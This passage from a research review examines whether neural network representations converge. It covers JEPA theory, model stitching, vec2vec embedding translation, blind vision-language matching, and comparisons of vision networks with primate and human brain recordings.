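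None of Huh and colleagues' three pressures is responsible. Ziyin and Chuang point out that all the solutions compute the same function, so they are equally simple as functions, and that their networks perform only one task. They also identify six conditions that break the perfect match:

- weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters;
- gradient flow, an idealised form of training without noise;
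- different transformations of the labels for the two networks;
- training that gets stuck before it reaches a best solution;
- features that appear in only one network's data;
- solutions that are too sharply curved for SGD to reach with steps of finite size.

Several conditions that prevent the theorem's perfect match are normal in practice. Huh and colleagues expect weight decay to help networks converge by favoring simple solutions, but in this model it prevents a perfect match. The theorem also requires networks to be trained on the same labels, whereas vision and language models usually predict different things. It also implies that every layer of a network has the same similarity structure, which is not true of ordinary deep networks. The theorem shows that training noise can produce perfect agreement, but explaining the agreement in real networks would require a version for nonlinear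 networks.

### What the training signal connects

In his doctoral thesis *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) explains representations by what training associates with each input, which he calls the context. A photograph's context is its label for a classifier and its caption for CLIP. For BERT, the context of a text is the same text with some words hidden. Zhai proves that many training methods reach their optimum when the representation captures the features of the input most strongly associated with features of the context. This resembles canonical correlation analysis (CCA), except that the features can be any functions instead of weighted sums.

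On this account, two large networks with the same context learn the same features even if their architectures differ. Once a network has captured the strongest features, making it larger adds little, so convergence should level off. However, two networks with the same features can differ by an invertible linear map. The theory also doesn't generally explain why networks would agree when their contexts differ, such as crops of photographs and the next words of documents.

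Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, address that case. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of views, such as two crops of one photograph. Training brings the representations of the two views together, while another term in the loss stops the network from giving every input the same representation. In the theorem, a finite set of scenes gives rise to photographs and captions, one of each per scene. If the photograph pairs and the caption pairs connect the same scenes equally often, replacing every photograph and caption with the name of its scene turns the two training problems into one. The solutions must therefore match:

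$$f_m(g_m(z))=Q_m\,h(z)$$

Here $g_m(z)$ is how modality $m$ records scene $z$, $h$ is a single representation of the scenes, and $Q_m$ is a rotation or reflection. Distances are therefore the same in every modality, a much stronger result than Roeder and colleagues' linear match.

The theorem also requires perfect training on unlimited data and a solution that is unique up to rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for one type of JEPA, but only assume it for the type they use in their experiments. If the two modalities' pairs connect different scenes, a further theorem limits how much the representations can differ. The proof also allows many captions per scene, as long as each caption identifies its scene. The caption "a bird" could describe many scenes, so this proof has the same gap as the PMI derivation.

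In practice, the choice of pairs matters. Balestriero and LeCun call two photographs or two captions of one scene "good views", because the scene is often all they share. Two altered copies of one caption are "bad views", because they also share its wording, which a photograph cannot capture. They argue that next-token prediction resembles a JEPA with bad views, because the beginning and continuation of a document share a style and an author. They tested this analogy by experiment, but it does not follow from the theorem.

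### A small text model against large language models

In the first test, Balestriero and LeCun trained text models of the same size on captions from Flickr30k, which has five captions for each photograph. The models' neighbour scores with DINOv2 were 0.232 when trained with good views, 0.132 with bad views and 0.122 with next-token prediction. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph at once raised its score only to 0.132, so the gain depends more on how training uses matching captions than on access to them.

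They then trained a model with 109 million parameters on the texts of 940 million web images and compared it with much larger language models on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs from the 2024 experiment:

| Text model | Parameters | Neighbour score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-token prediction, same web texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
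| JEPA with bad views, same web texts | 109 million | 0.088 |

The small model also led on linear CKA and on a collection of 5,000 photographs. In a separate comparison, a model with good views reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, about the same as next-token prediction after 900 million, or 42 times as many. Each good-view sample contained three texts, however, so next-token prediction used only 14 times as much text. The gap may be smaller still, because Balestriero and LeCun did not score the next-token model earlier in training, when it might already have reached a similar level.

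These results are good evidence that model size and the amount of text alone do not determine agreement with vision models. They do not confirm the theorem, because no experiment met all its conditions. DINOv2, for example, learned from crops of single photographs, which are bad views by the paper's definition. A test on video clips, in which both sides could have good views, gave scores of 0.067 when both did and 0.039 when neither did. The order is as predicted, but both scores are far from perfect agreement.

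The lead over the large language models is also somewhat fragile. The 0.184 is an average over three training runs, and including a fourth run, which used a different setting and reached only 0.121, lowers it to 0.168. Balestriero and LeCun tuned the training settings only for the good-view models. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, give a reason to expect JEPAs to be unstable on text. A hidden word often has several valid replacements, and a network that must predict a single representation for all of them tends towards an average that may mean little. Matching two complete descriptions of a scene partly avoids this problem, but a few of Balestriero and LeCun's early runs still collapsed.

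The most important qualification is that producing good views requires knowing which texts describe the same scene. For the web images, two of the three texts came from a captioning model that processes images with CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced these captions with a paraphrase written from the original text alone, the score in a smaller run fell from 0.107 to 0.060. So although the text model never processed an image, much of its agreement with vision models depended on a captioning model that had.

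## Can one model's representation be translated into another's?

A neighbour score of 0.16 or a CKA of 0.9 is hard to interpret in practical terms. A more direct test is to convert one network's vectors into another's and check whether they still work in the second network.

### Stitching two networks together

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced model stitching. They joined the lower layers of three image networks to the upper layers of AlexNet, an early network of similar design, and trained only a simple stitching layer between them, using labelled ImageNet photographs.

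AlexNet on its own named the wrong object 43 per cent of the time. The error of the stitched networks depended on where the join was and on what the lower layers had learned from:

| Training data of the lower layers | Error, joined at layer 1 | Error, joined at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | 43% | 50% |
| ImageNet and Places | 43% | 52% |
| Places (scenes) | 43% | 65% |

Without a stitching layer, the error was above 99 per cent. The first layers were therefore interchangeable once a simple map translated between them, but the fifth layer was partly specific to the training data.

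Bansal and colleagues later defined a stitching penalty. If $B_{\le\ell}$ is the first $\ell$ layers of one network and $A_{>\ell}$ the remaining layers of another, the penalty is

$$\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}\big)-\mathcal{L}(A)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the task and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of maps that the stitching layer may use. This set has to be small, because a powerful stitching layer could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network to a trained one and found a high penalty, especially at deep layers. When they retrained all the upper layers instead of using a simple stitch, the test could fail to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

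Stitching ignores anything the upper layers don't use. For example, Bansal and colleagues note that adding 1,000 random numbers to a representation lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can discard them. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, whereas CKA can only show that they differ. For instance, the lower layers of a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. The early layers of a network trained only to separate animals from objects were as good as those of a network trained on all ten labels, but the similarity was largely confined to the first half of the network. All these experiments used image classifiers.

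### Describing items by their similarity to anchors

Stitching needs a newly trained layer for every pair of networks. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They replace each item's vector with a list of its similarities to a fixed set of anchor items $a_1,\dots,a_m$:

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(f(x),f(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \cos(f(x),f(a_m))\big)$$

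In the earlier example with two birds and a trout, the sparrow is (0.8, 0.9) in one network and (9, −8) in the other. With the robin and the trout as anchors, the sparrow's relative representation is (0.99, 0.92) in both. Upper layers trained on one network's relative representations can use the other's directly.

This works perfectly only if the two networks differ by no more than a rotation and a change of scale, because stretching some directions more than others changes the cosines. It also requires corresponding anchors. Two vision models can use the same photographs, but for a vision model and a language model, someone has to supply photographs paired with captions.

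### Translating text vectors without any pairs

A text encoder turns a passage into a single vector, which search systems use to find passages on similar subjects. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translate vectors from one text encoder to another without any matched examples. Their method, vec2vec, learns from a million vectors from each encoder. The two sets of vectors come from different passages in the same dataset of search queries and Wikipedia answers.

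vec2vec trains a network to convert vectors from either encoder into a shared space, and from there into either encoder's space. The training has four aims:

- A second network, trained to spot translated vectors among real ones, should fail. The same applies to vectors from the two encoders in the shared space.
- A vector converted into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space should return unchanged.
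- So should a vector translated into the other encoder's space and back again.
- The inner products between passages should be the same before and after translation.

The first aim, reproducing the overall cloud of vectors, is not enough, because a translation could achieve it and still put a passage about robins where a passage about tax law belongs. For one pair of encoders, dropping either the round-trip aim or the inner-product aim reduced the share of correct matches from 91 per cent to zero.

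To test a translation, Jha and colleagues took new passages in batches of 8,192. They counted a translated vector as correct if the target encoder's vector for the same passage was closer to it than any of the other 8,191. Three of the five main encoders were built on the same earlier model, BERT, and their vectors matched at least 99 per cent of the time with no translation. The informative cases are the 14 translations between encoders built on different models, where untranslated vectors almost never matched:

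| Test | Candidates | Correct matches, worst to best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, Wikipedia passages | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first row is remarkable because guessing would be right about once in 8,000 attempts. The shape of each cloud of vectors therefore contains nearly enough information to match each vector to its passage. The translations also preserved some of the meaning. Given only translated vectors of emails from the energy company Enron, an existing text-reconstruction tool recovered information about up to 80 per cent of the emails for some pairs of encoders. Jha and colleagues therefore warn that a leaked database of vectors can expose the documents behind it, even if the attacker doesn't know which encoder produced the vectors.

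The medical records are a much harder test. They probably resemble one another more than Wikipedia passages do, so the correct match depends on finer distinctions, and the translator was trained on a different kind of text. The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its target hardly reflects this difficulty, since it was still between 0.66 and 0.85 for these records. The share of correct matches is more useful, because one of the simpler methods that Jha and colleagues tried for comparison reached a similarity of 0.85 on Wikipedia passages while matching almost none of them correctly.

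The results with CLIP are weaker evidence about images than they seem, because the items in this test were all texts.

Jha and colleagues regard their findings as compelling evidence for what they call the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is stronger than the original hypothesis because it requires a translation that can be learned without paired examples, but it covers only networks with the same modality and training objective. The experiments provide little evidence about whether representations converge as models scale, because the five encoders are all small (109 to 278 million parameters) and the main tests did not compare small encoders with large ones. Training was also unstable, so the team kept the best of several runs. The translator is a nonlinear network, which gives it considerable freedom to reshape the vectors. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations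 for the same kind of task.

### Matching pictures and words blind

Translation between vision and language without pairs is harder. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried a simpler version in which the items are whole categories, such as "cat" and "airplane". The procedure has three steps:

1. Average a vision model's vectors for many photographs of each category, and a language model's vectors for several phrases that name it.
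2. Calculate the distances between categories within each model.
3. Find the one-to-one assignment $\pi$ of pictures to words that makes the two sets of distances agree best:

$$\pi^*=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\big(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert-\lVert y_{\pi(i)}-y_{\pi(j)}\rVert\big)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the average picture vector of category $i$, and $y_{\pi(i)}$ is the word vector assigned to it. With ten categories there are about 3.6 million possible assignments, so a computer can find the best one with certainty.

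An assignment can fit perfectly and still be wrong. In the earlier six-item example, network A places the birds near the fish and far from the trees, while network B places them near the trees and far from the fish. Matching every fish in A to a tree in B makes all the distances agree exactly, but only the two birds get the right partners. Researchers therefore have to check the result against the true labels.

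Schnaus and colleagues tested more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. Most pairings of a vision model with a language model did better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. The best vision model, DINOv2, assigned 80 per cent of the categories correctly on CIFAR-10 and 100 per cent on CINIC-10, which has the same ten categories, six animals and four vehicles. If the distances only separated animals from vehicles, two of the ten assignments would be correct on average, so the best models must share finer structure.

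The CIFAR-10 result varied with the photographs used in the averages. In one comparison with DINOv2, accuracy averaged 69.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 24 points. How a vision model was trained seemed to matter more than its size, which gives little support to the idea that scale drives agreement.

For larger tests, Schnaus and colleagues used subsets of two collections with 100 categories each. They used the true pairing to select the categories whose distances agreed best across the two modalities, then tested whether their method could recover the pairing without being given it. Accuracy was often high below about 40 categories and fell as the number grew. Because the categories were selected for this agreement, the results show that some sets of categories can be matched, but not that a typical set can. Part of the drop in accuracy may be due to the search method, which could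 no longer guarantee the best assignment beyond 40 categories.

As a demonstration, the team sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters without using labels and matched the clusters to words. This method labelled up to 51 per cent of the photographs correctly, which is far above chance but far below the accuracy of an ordinary classifier.

Some of the match between pictures and words is present in the photographs before a network has learned anything. Schnaus and colleagues compared captions with photographs, then shuffled more and more of the pairs. Agreement with a language model fell steadily for trained vision models, but it also fell for untrained networks and raw pixels, though from a lower starting point. They suggest this is because related categories often have similar colours and backgrounds, such as the green landscapes behind many animals.

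Koepke and colleagues object that results like these come from restricted settings and do not scale to real data. They found that the neighbour score collapses in large collections, which supports the objection for vision and language. The objection applies less to vec2vec on Wikipedia text, where it picked the right passage out of thousands, although the results on medical records suggest that translation between text encoders has a similar weakness.

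### Matching single features

Two representations could also share individual features even if their overall layouts differ. In 2015, Li and colleagues found that some units have a close counterpart in another copy of the same network and others have none. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid and colleagues compared vision models with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found units common to these models that correspond to similar visual concepts.

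A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so units are hard to match between models. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network trained to rebuild a representation from a few active features in a dictionary of thousands. Lan and colleagues used such features to compare language models, and Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) used them to compare vision models.

The share of features that match is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose a feature is active on one text out of 1,000, and the other model has 10,000 features that are each active on one text at random. About ten of them will match the first feature perfectly by chance. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the texts, as Gröger and colleagues did for similarity scores. The share also depends on how close a match must be and how large the dictionaries are, so the same share could describe very different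 situations.

### When a translation works for the wrong reason

A successful stitch shows that the upper layers can use the representation they receive, but it may carry different information from the one they received before. Correlated features can mislead here, as they can in encoding models. Suppose one network recognises robins by the red breast and another by the shape of the beak, and every robin in the training photographs has both. A stitching layer trained on labels can feed the first network's red-breast signal into the second network's upper layers in place of the beak signal, and accuracy stays high.

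Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) develop this objection in *Functional alignment can mislead*, which Koepke and colleagues summarise as showing that networks can agree in function even when their internal representations are misaligned. The problem is worst for tasks with few labels. If a lower network sorted photographs into ten tight clusters, one per label, and kept no other information about them, it could still be stitched into almost any classifier with the same ten labels.

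One remedy is to train the stitching layer to reproduce the other network's vectors instead of its final answers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that this can be too strict, because it penalises differences that the upper layers ignore, while training on answers can be too forgiving. As a compromise, it proposes training the stitched network to reproduce the other network's processing from the join to the second-to-last layer. Lenc and Vedaldi had already found this conflict when they trained maps to undo the effect of flipping a photograph, because in the deeper layers the maps that best restored the classification did not best restore the vectors.

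### Shared representations and different reasoning

Two models can also have similar representations at one stage and process them differently afterwards. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for this in 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. For each model, they found the first layer from which a linear classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. They called the layers before this point pre-decision and the rest post-decision. The average CKA between 14 of the models was 0.875 in the pre-decision layers and 0.274 in the post-decision layers.

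Usama and Chang conclude that language models share a way of encoding their inputs but not a way of reasoning. Layer width cannot easily explain the large drop, because the layers of a language model usually all have the same width. But the measurements come from the last token of the problem, before the model has written its answer. Late layers prepare the next token, so models with different vocabularies and phrasing may differ there even if they solved the problem the same way. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

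Usama and Chang cite stitching as further evidence that late layers differ. Bansal and colleagues' results are more mixed, since they found that stitching image networks of the same architecture caused only small losses at every layer.

Two other findings are weaker than they first appear:

- Models were more similar on the problems that most of them failed (CKA of 0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830). If models converge by learning the truth, one would expect the opposite. But the difference was clear only for science and misconceptions. It was negligible for common sense, and it reversed for mathematics.
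- A classifier trained to predict one model's correct answers also predicted another model's with 66 per cent accuracy, and removing the directions it relied on changed only 5.5 per cent of answers in the larger of two tests. Usama and Chang infer that models share information about correctness without using it. But always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time, so the classifier had found little information to remove.

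The comparison with untrained models matters more for the platonic hypothesis. Models with random parameters had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, against 0.612 for trained models, and a neighbour score was also higher for the untrained models. Shuffling the inputs would not remove this kind of similarity, because untrained networks with similar designs still transform the same text in similar ways. A high score between trained language models therefore isn't enough to show that training made them more alike. But this doesn't rule out the trend that Huh and colleagues reported, in which larger trained models are more alike than smaller ones.

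### What translation adds to a similarity score

A stitching penalty of 3 percentage points means that accuracy falls by that much when the lower layers are replaced, whereas nobody can say how much accuracy would be lost at a CKA of 0.8. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that a measure of kernel alignment, the family to which CKA belongs, can bound the error after stitching. But a stitch can also succeed when CKA is low, as the example with 1,000 random numbers shows.

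A similarity score measures how well two structures agree under a known pairing, while vec2vec and blind matching have to recover the pairing from the structures themselves. Their success also rules out the explanation that the translator created the agreement from matched examples. That explanation does apply to methods such as the one in *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Yoon, Kim and Yue, 2026), which trains extra networks on matched images and texts to align existing vision and language models.

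However, the pairing can be recovered even when the structures are not nearly identical, so a matching rate of 98 per cent does not mean that two representations are 98 per cent alike. Suppose we want to identify one passage among 8,192 and already know how the others pair up. We can compare its distances to the other 8,191 passages in both encoders. If those distances were independent of one another, a correlation of 0.1 between the two encoders' distances would be enough to identify the passage, because the best wrong candidate would typically reach only about 0.04. Real distances are not independent, so the advantage is smaller, but many weak agreements can still add up to a correct match.

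The main gap in these translation studies is that they provide little evidence on whether representations converge as models scale. Bansal and colleagues varied the width of small image networks, and Schnaus and colleagues found that size mattered less than training method. A direct test would train translators between pairs of small encoders and between pairs of large ones on the same texts, then check whether the translators for the large pairs make fewer errors or need fewer examples.

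## Do better vision models resemble the visual brain more?

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain responses from a network's representation, so it is also a kind of translation. Researchers have fitted encoding models to hundreds of vision networks, small and large, which provides much more direct evidence about scale than the studies that translate between networks.

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted the responses of neurons in macaque IT cortex. Linsley, Feng and Serre recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons more closely than one trained to predict their responses. These results raised the hope that progress in AI would produce better models of the brain as a by-product. Networks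 trained without labels later predicted the responses well too, so classifying objects is probably not the only task that leads to such a match.

### The link reverses at high accuracy

The Brain-Score benchmark includes the IT recordings that Yamins and colleagues used, so newer networks can be tested on the same neurons. It scores each network by the layer that best predicts the neurons' responses. Linsley and colleagues found that these scores rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70 per cent, where networks explained about half of the variance in the responses. The scores declined among more accurate networks. Mineault (2026) writes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that the neuroscientist Jim DiCarlo had noticed around 2018 that newer models seemed to match the brain less well.

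Brain-Score accepts entries under pseudonyms, so outsiders may know little about how a network was trained. Linsley and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks from a public library that covers a decade of computer vision. They also used different recordings, from monkeys looking at various points in natural photographs. Of these networks, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. The fit to the neural recordings again rose and then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beat people on the recognition test, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a lightweight network from 2019.

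Among networks below the turning point in accuracy, the fit improved with accuracy and with the size of the training dataset. Among those above it, no design choice, including the number of parameters, the number of layers and the diversity of the training data, explained why some fitted better than others.

The trend lines in this study follow the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy. Such a line has to fall somewhere unless the most accurate network also fits best, so a downward slope alone is not surprising. The stronger evidence is that the correlation between accuracy and fit changed sign, and that EVA-02, a highly accurate network, had lost four years of progress in fit.

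Linsley and colleagues suspect that the most accurate networks use visual strategies that primates do not. To test this, they used an online game in which people mark the parts of a photograph that identify the object. They then mapped the pixels that most affected each network's decision and correlated these maps with maps of what people had marked. A network trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to cause mistakes, matched the human maps best and captured about half of their variance. More accurate networks matched them less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

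The team also trained networks to classify objects while keeping their maps close to the human ones, a method they call harmonisation. The harmonised networks predicted IT neurons significantly better, so the decline is not inevitable. But harmonisation depends on data about people, so this result doesn't support the idea that networks arrive at the brain's representation just by learning about the world.

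### Behaviour keeps improving while the neural fit levels off

Published networks differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of scale. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks from scratch under controlled conditions. They varied the architecture, width and depth, and trained most of the networks on ImageNet or on EcoSet, a collection of over 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The training sets ranged from one photograph per category to a full collection.

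The researchers compared the networks with recordings from four stages of the visual pathway. For the early areas, they used 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2, with 315 images of textures. For the later areas, they used 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT, with 2,560 images. A separate behavioural test used 240 images to check whether the networks confused the same pairs of objects as primates did.

Both kinds of score rose with the amount of computation used in training, but they followed different curves:

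$$S_{\text{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,\tilde C^{-0.06}\qquad S_{\text{neurons}}=0.48-0.55\,\tilde C^{-0.16}$$

Here $S$ is the score as a share of the maximum possible given the noise in the data, and $\tilde C$ is the training computation in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations. The neural score is a share of the highest possible correlation, so 0.48 does not mean 48 per cent of the variance. The curves give these values:

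| Training computation | Behaviour | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ operations | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| $10^{20}$ operations | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| $10^{22}$ operations | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.48 |

In the second row, the neural score is already close to its limit, while the behavioural score is still far below its limit of 1. That limit of 1 should not be taken too literally. By the same formula, a score of 0.9 would take very roughly $10^{32}$ operations, a trillion times the computation in the second row. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

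A network's behavioural match to primates can improve without its neural fit improving, because it can make the same confusions as primates without organising its internal features as the inferior temporal (IT) cortex does.

Networks trained with a self-supervised method, which learns from unlabelled images, also levelled off, so the plateau did not depend on labels. Adding data helped more than adding parameters. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that a hundredfold increase in computation is best used for about 25 times as much data and a network four times as large. The content of the data also mattered. Networks trained only on photographs of places fell below the general trend, and training on handwritten digits hardly improved the fit.

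It is not clear why Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues found a decline. Most of Gokce and Schrimpf's 600 networks learned from ImageNet or EcoSet, whereas the library of published networks that Linsley and colleagues used includes many trained on far larger internet datasets. The decline could therefore come from newer training recipes rather than size. However, Linsley and colleagues found that the training data made no detectable difference among the more accurate networks.

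### A small rise in human brain recordings

*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec et al., 2025) found that larger models matched human brain activity better. It compared eight versions of DINOv3, a successor to the DINOv2 model used in the studies of vision and language. Five versions had between 21 million and 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.7 billion images. The other three each had 300 million parameters and were trained on 10 million images. One of these was trained on ordinary photographs, another on satellite images and the third on microscope images of cells.

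The brain data came from two existing collections. In one, eight people each viewed 10,000 scenes in a powerful fMRI scanner. In the other, four people viewed 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the brain's magnetic fields from moment to moment. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual brain responses.

Size, length of training and type of image all affected the fit to the fMRI data. At the end of training, the scores for four of the model sizes were:

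| Parameters | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

These numbers are low because they average over many small volumes of brain tissue, including some that the images barely affect. In the best-predicted volume, the correlation reached about 0.45 with the 7-billion-parameter model.

The differences between sizes are statistically reliable but small. Each model has roughly four times as many parameters as the one before, and the successive gains are 0.005, 0.004 and 0.002. The comparison excluded the 7-billion-parameter model, but its separately reported average of 0.09 gives no sign of a further rise. The scores seem to be approaching a plateau.

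Training had a much larger effect. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 0.03 to 0.09, and the score reached half its final value after about 2 per cent of the training. All three kinds of image improved the fit, but ordinary photographs improved it most, both in early visual areas and in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because people's brains have had experience of such scenes but not of satellite images or cells.

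The fit to early visual areas emerged first and the fit to prefrontal regions last, and the delay correlated at 0.91 with a region's distance from V1. The regions whose fit emerged last were also those that expand most between infancy and adulthood. This suggests a parallel with human development, but the evidence comes from a small number of regions and only from adult brains.

### How far the studies really conflict

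The three studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Linsley and colleagues | Gokce and Schrimpf | Raugel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains | Monkeys | Monkeys | Humans |
| Recordings | Electrodes in IT | Electrodes in V1, V2, V4 and IT | fMRI and MEG across the cortex |
| Networks | Hundreds of published models | Over 600 trained from scratch | Eight versions of DINOv3 |
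| What varied | Accuracy, along with much else | Architecture, size and data | Size, training length and image type |
| Fit to the brain | Rose, then fell | Rose, then levelled off | Rose in shrinking steps |

All three studies used regression, so the choice between regression and RSA cannot explain the difference. But the scores are not all on the same scale, because Gokce and Schrimpf divided theirs by the maximum that noise allows, while Raugel and colleagues reported raw correlations.

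The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different brain regions. In the human study, larger models improved the fit mainly in prefrontal regions and hardly at all in V1 and V2. The monkey recordings did not include prefrontal cortex. Within the visual pathway, Gokce and Schrimpf also found that later stages gained more from scale than early ones, so the two studies may have measured different parts of the same pattern. fMRI could add to the difference because it averages over many neurons, and a network could match the average without matching the individual neurons.

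The studies also compared different networks. Raugel and colleagues changed only the size of one model, DINOv3, while Linsley and colleagues compared networks of many different designs from a ten-year period. A larger DINOv3 can therefore fit the brain slightly better than a smaller one even if the field as a whole has moved towards designs that fit it worse. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to other architectures and training objectives.

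Weak vision networks become more like the brain as they learn. For strong networks, the best case so far is a gain of about 0.01 in correlation for fifty times as many parameters. None of these findings supports the claim that vision models keep getting closer to the brain as they improve.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Even the gains in fit may overstate the resemblance, because all three studies predicted in one direction only, from the network to the brain. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada tested the other direction in a study published in March 2026. SciTechDaily and Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) describe the method:

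1. Two monkeys viewed 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, faces and chairs, while electrodes recorded from 288 sites in IT cortex. A further 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other stylised versions.
2. The researchers gave the same images to artificial networks.
3. They predicted the neural responses from the network's units, as in an ordinary encoding model.
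4. They then reversed the test and predicted the network's units from the neural responses.
5. As a control, they predicted each monkey's responses from the other's.

The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons did not predict many of the networks' units well. The two monkeys' responses predicted each other without such a gap.

The gap can arise, for example, if a brain region represents only shape and animacy, while each unit in a network mixes these equally with texture and background, and all four vary independently. Regression can recover shape and animacy from a set of such units, so an ordinary encoding model, which predicts the region from the network, would be perfect apart from noise. Predicting the network from the region would explain only half of each unit's variance, because the region contains nothing about texture or background.

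A larger network usually has more features, so the regression has more to draw on when it predicts brain activity. According to Exame, increasing a model's capacity or optimising it for a single task improved the usual prediction of neurons from model features but worsened the reverse prediction. The larger DINOv3 models could therefore have fitted the human recordings better while also acquiring more features that the brain lacks, but Raugel and colleagues did not measure this.

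The control with two monkeys makes it unlikely that the asymmetry is just an artefact of regression, but it cannot fully rule out a sampling problem. The 288 recording sites sample only a fraction of the neurons in IT. If the electrodes missed the same kinds of neuron in both animals, each monkey's responses would still predict the other's equally well, and some of the unexplained network units might correspond to neurons that nobody recorded.

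Some evidence suggests that the unexplained units are less brain-like. The monkeys and 80 people performed 45 tasks in which they had to tell one object from another. The parts of a network that corresponded best to the neural responses were also better at predicting how both groups performed. Mineault adds that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks did better in the reverse test. He suggests that ordinary networks pick up many brittle features, which help with a particular set of photographs but do not generalise. This fits Linsley and colleagues' finding that a network trained to resist adversarial attacks came closest to the human maps of important pixels.

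### Networks that have learned nothing

If resemblance to the brain comes from learning about the world, a network with random parameters should show little of it. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University tested this in a 2025 study. As SciTechDaily reports, they built dozens of untrained networks of three types:

- convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image;
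- transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them;
- fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

They then compared the networks' responses to pictures of objects, people and animals with those of humans and other primates. Adding many more units had little effect on how closely the transformers and fully connected networks resembled the brain. But the convolutional networks became more like the brain as they grew, and eventually rivalled conventional trained networks.

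The convolutional design itself seems to matter. Its filters respond to local patterns wherever they occur, so the network has a structure suited to images before any training. A very wide network also gives regression many random features, some of which will predict the brain by chance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other two types gained many more units too and improved little.

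Gokce and Schrimpf found something similar. Before training, their fully convolutional networks already fitted the neural recordings well, while vision transformers fitted them less well and needed more data to improve. With enough training, the architectures fitted about equally well. The human study also used a transformer, so we would expect its low score of 0.03 before training. The large gain from training might have been smaller with a convolutional network.

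Training therefore still matters, but only part of a trained network's score can reflect what it has learned. Suppose a convolutional network scores 0.35 before training and 0.45 after. Only the difference of 0.10 can be due to learning, but a researcher who tested only the trained network would attribute the full 0.45 to it. This is a serious complication for the platonic hypothesis, because an untrained network has no model of the statistics of the world, so any resemblance it has to the brain must come from something else. Bonner suggests that evolution may have settled on a design similar to the network's for good reason. That would also be a kind of convergence, between engineers and evolution, but it would not require networks to become more brain-like as they scale.

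### Does a good prediction explain anything?

On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault. They disagreed about whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). A new type of model prompted the debate. In 2026, Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building large networks that learn from recordings of human or mouse brains. They hope these networks will keep improving with more data, as language models have. A good fit from such a model would be little evidence for or against the platonic hypothesis, because the model would have learned the brain's responses directly.

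Researchers have drawn explanations from predictive models before. Linsley and colleagues cite researchers who trained networks to reproduce recordings from the salamander retina, then examined the networks' units and found mechanisms for responses to motion that had been poorly understood. It is also much easier to run thousands of experiments on a network than on an animal.

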